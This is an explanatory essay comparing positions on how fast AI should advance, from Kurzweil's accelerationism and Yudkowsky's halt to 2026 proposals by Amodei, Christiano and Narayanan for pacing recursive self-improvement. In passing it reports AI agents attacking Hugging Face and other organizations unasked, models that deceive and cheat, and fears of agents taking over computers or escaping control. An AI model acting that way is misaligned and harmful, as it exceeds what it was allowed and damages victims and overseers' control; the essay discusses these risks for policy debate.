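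| Speed of progress | Who gets ahead | Machines' values | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but smooth | Everyone who adopts the technology | Human, because people merge with the machines or direct them | Accelerate, with few bans or none |
| Possibly explosive | One project | Bad unless designers take great care | Build a friendly AI before anyone builds an unfriendly one |
| Possibly explosive | Whoever gets there first, using methods nobody understands | Almost certainly bad | Stop everywhere |
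| Fast and getting faster | A few companies, with other countries close behind | Good if developers have enough time | Slow down at the front |
| Limited by how fast people and institutions change | Nobody for long | Less important while people keep control | Carry on with ordinary safeguards |

### The case for acceleration

Kurzweil worked out his position in an argument with Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems. In 2000 Joy proposed that humanity give up whole fields of research that could lead to self-copying machines or engineered plagues. Kurzweil replied that the same fields would produce cures, so giving them up would condemn millions to suffering that technology could end. He also argued that only a totalitarian state could enforce such a broad ban, and that it would drive the work underground, where responsible scientists could not prepare defences. He does accept narrow bans,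 for example on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. In 2023 he declined to sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4. He thought the threshold was too vague, and expected anyone who paused to fall behind companies and countries that didn't.

Delaying advanced AI means more deaths if it would have saved lives. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more. But with about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay still saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Kurzweil's argument therefore works only if delay does almost nothing for safety. He believes this about broad bans, because he expects them to move dangerous research elsewhere rather than stop it.

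The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went much further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He names Kurzweil among the patron saints of techno-optimism and describes accelerationism as deliberately driving technology forward to fulfil the law of accelerating returns. But in Kurzweil's account the law holds without a deliberate push, since his curve for computing rose steadily through two world wars and the Great Depression. If progress follows the curve whatever people do, neither a manifesto nor a pause can change its pace much. Andreessen can reasonably worry about a pause if progress depends on what people do, but in that case he can't rely on the law.

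They also disagree about risk. Kurzweil takes the dangers seriously and wants more work on defences. Andreessen's list of enemy ideas includes "existential risk", the precautionary principle and tech ethics. In another essay from 2023, he dismissed the fear that AI might decide to kill people, arguing that AI is code that people own and control. Although his position doesn't require anyone to merge with a machine, it depends on people staying in control. AI agents attacked real organizations during safety tests in 2026, which is a reason not to take that control for granted.

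### From building it first to stopping it

The Singularity Institute started in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner. Yudkowsky later concluded that a superintelligent machine would not be friendly by default, so he wanted a small team to solve that problem and then build the first such machine. The plan makes sense if one project can pull far ahead, because a friendly machine with a decisive lead could, without a treaty, stop anyone from building an unfriendly one.

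Deep learning undermined the plan, although Yudkowsky kept most of his premises. Large companies ran the leading projects, using methods he thought nobody could make safe, and his institute's mathematical research had not produced a design. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments, and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods.

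Proponents of a halt need the ban on research because better algorithms weaken any limit on computing power. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the limit has to fall 27-fold in three years to keep AI's capabilities where they are. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre much more easily than they can find an idea in somebody's notebook, so a halt would get harder to enforce the longer it lasted.

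Goertzel thought a sudden takeoff unlikely, but in his 2012 commentary on Chalmers's paper he asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny" to delay the singularity until people understood it better. The nanny would be only somewhat more intelligent than humans, but would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would prevent anyone from building dangerous technology, avoid rapidly improving itself, and hand over control within 200 years. Goertzel proposed studying the idea but was not sure it was a good one. The nanny would have to keep its goals and correctly judge what most people would object to, so its builders would have to solve much of the friendliness problem before gaining the extra time to work on it.

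### Asking for the power to slow down

The main proposals of 2026 rely on governments and companies rather than a machine. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The signatories, who now number 1,171, argue that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

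The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down yet, so people with very different expectations could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also signed, though he expects AI to take three to four years to surpass top experts at all computer-based work, according to a summary that Lambert (2026) gives in *Where I stand on RSI*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

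In September, 22 researchers issued a warning in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief scientist of OpenAI, along with Davidson and Eth, who had estimated the returns to AI research for Forethought. They considered an explosion far from certain, but warned that a year's worth of advances could happen in weeks, and that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close", as Olson reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026). They asked for mandatory reporting of incidents, independent evaluators and ways to pause some AI work. According to a Korean news report, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (정, 2026), they also asked that companies be required to tell governments how much of their research AI does, that regulators station supervisors inside the companies, and that governments make emergency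 plans for job losses and international conflict.

Reporting is the easiest of these requests to justify, because it would be useful whoever is right about the speed of an intelligence explosion. Companies already have most of the numbers that economists need to estimate the strength of the feedback loop.

### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the employees' statement and then called for an actual slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can use them to learn how such behaviour arises. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce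 the risk.

In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working within companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the AI frontier. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

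Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

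A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If each generation has to wait 14 days before it can help build the next, at most 26 generations fit into a year, even if training takes no time. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, only four to six fit. If each generation is 50 per cent better at AI research than the last, research ability could grow at most about 38,000-fold in a year with the 14-day wait, but only 5- to 11-fold with the longer ones. The longer waits would therefore hold back even an extremely fast explosion, as long as companies couldn't avoid them by making many upgrades too small to count as a much more capable model. A 14-day wait would hardly slow such an explosion, and it makes little difference now, when training a leading model takes months.

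The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that AI will need six more generations to get beyond Anthropic's control, so six waits of 14 days would give humanity 84 extra days. The longer waits would give it 12 to 18 months, which is about what Amodei asked for. But Häggström also assumes that no progress happens during the waits, and older models could continue the research.

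Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer waits unless its competitors do the same. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should stop, or at least delay, whatever their competitors do. Several companies are nearly level, so Anthropic's stopping would delay the most advanced AI by a few months at most. It might achieve more as a warning, which is why supporters call this policy "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

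### Who gains from the rules

Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from them. The question reflects a suspicion that leading companies want rules that keep smaller competitors out, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this before.

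Some of his rules could have that effect. If a set of audits costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $100 million spends 20%. Unless the law exempts smaller developers, this is a strong objection to expensive audits and risk assessments. It is a weak objection to the waiting period, because that delays companies at the frontier and gives the others time to catch up.

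### Christiano's pause

Christiano wants to go further than Amodei. In September he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). By November he wanted developers to stop improving the algorithms behind the most advanced AI until security and alignment were ready, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

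Christiano's argument for pausing before such a system exists is mostly about theft. A company might build a very powerful AI and hold it back for safety tests, but he thinks there is a good chance that someone would steal it or the methods used to build it. Hanson expected leaks to stop any one project from dominating the world. Christiano thinks a careful company could lose control of its system to a careless one through leaks, so it needs much better security before building it.

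Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo wants companies to slow down substantially. Erdil puts the odds of an explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts them at over 50. In the discussion Patel hosted in November, they agreed that these estimates are not hugely different and that either is high enough to require a serious plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a safe outcome may need a global treaty.

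A 20 per cent chance of something so drastic would normally justify expensive precautions, so the odds alone don't explain why the two disagree about a pause. They also disagree about how well powerful AI would treat people. Timing matters too, because a pause that starts before most people understand what is at stake may be hard to sustain.

### Carrying on with ordinary safeguards

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations take a long time to adopt new methods. They recommend making society more resilient, for example by improving computer security, monitoring AI systems and limiting what each system is allowed to do. They oppose policies that confine advanced AI to a few trusted companies, because this concentrates power and lets one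 failure affect everyone. If progress is as gradual as they expect, people can deal with problems as they appear.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its research work did not change this view. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI doesn't automatically speed up progress, and that progress could speed up without leading to an intelligence explosion. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but they still need engineers, and it isn't clear that their products are much better for users. Narayanan expects AI to take over every task that people can specify, while people keep the essential work between tasks that is hard to put into words.

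He welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to check what AI is doing. He worries about "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people. He thinks regulators should target that loop rather than the amount of computing power a company uses. He also quotes OpenAI's statement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

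Narayanan and Amodei would both restrict the removal of people from AI research, although Narayanan expects slow change and Amodei fears that AI could advance faster than people can control it. A rule against removing people will have little downside if Narayanan is right that they will remain essential to the research. If he is wrong, companies will have a strong incentive to remove them, and the rule could matter a great deal.

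Lambert calls himself a moderate. He still expects friction to prevent runaway self-improvement, and he thinks the competitive, anxious culture of the leading AI companies amplifies every concern. The step from incidents with AI agents to human extinction "feels very religious" to him. He warns that exaggeration does harm too, citing the safety debates of 2023 and 2024, which cast doubt on the future of open-source AI over risks that did not appear when predicted. But he admits the companies may have made frightening breakthroughs they haven't published, and says fundamental new ideas produced by AI would change his mind. He wants people to argue about specific, measurable abilities, since AI will not become a "remote worker" or an "AI researcher" all at once.

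### Whether an explosion is the right question

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) complains that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He thinks this is the wrong question, because steady progress is enough to bring the risks. For example, an AI that can help someone engineer a plague is equally dangerous whether it took ten weeks or ten years to develop.

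One of Amodei's own examples supports Smith. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would require agents more capable than today's, but not a superintelligence.

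The best answer to Smith is that speed determines how much time people have to react. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force more than three years later, in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. If AI had been advancing twice as fast, they would have faced six and a half years' worth of progress in that time. At ten times the speed, they would have faced more than thirty years' worth.

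Smith is right that governments need protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases whether or not an explosion is coming. But if progress is steady, legislators can correct a bad law after a few years, while in an explosion the correction might come too late. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore calls for governments to have the means to slow AI down before they know whether they will need them.
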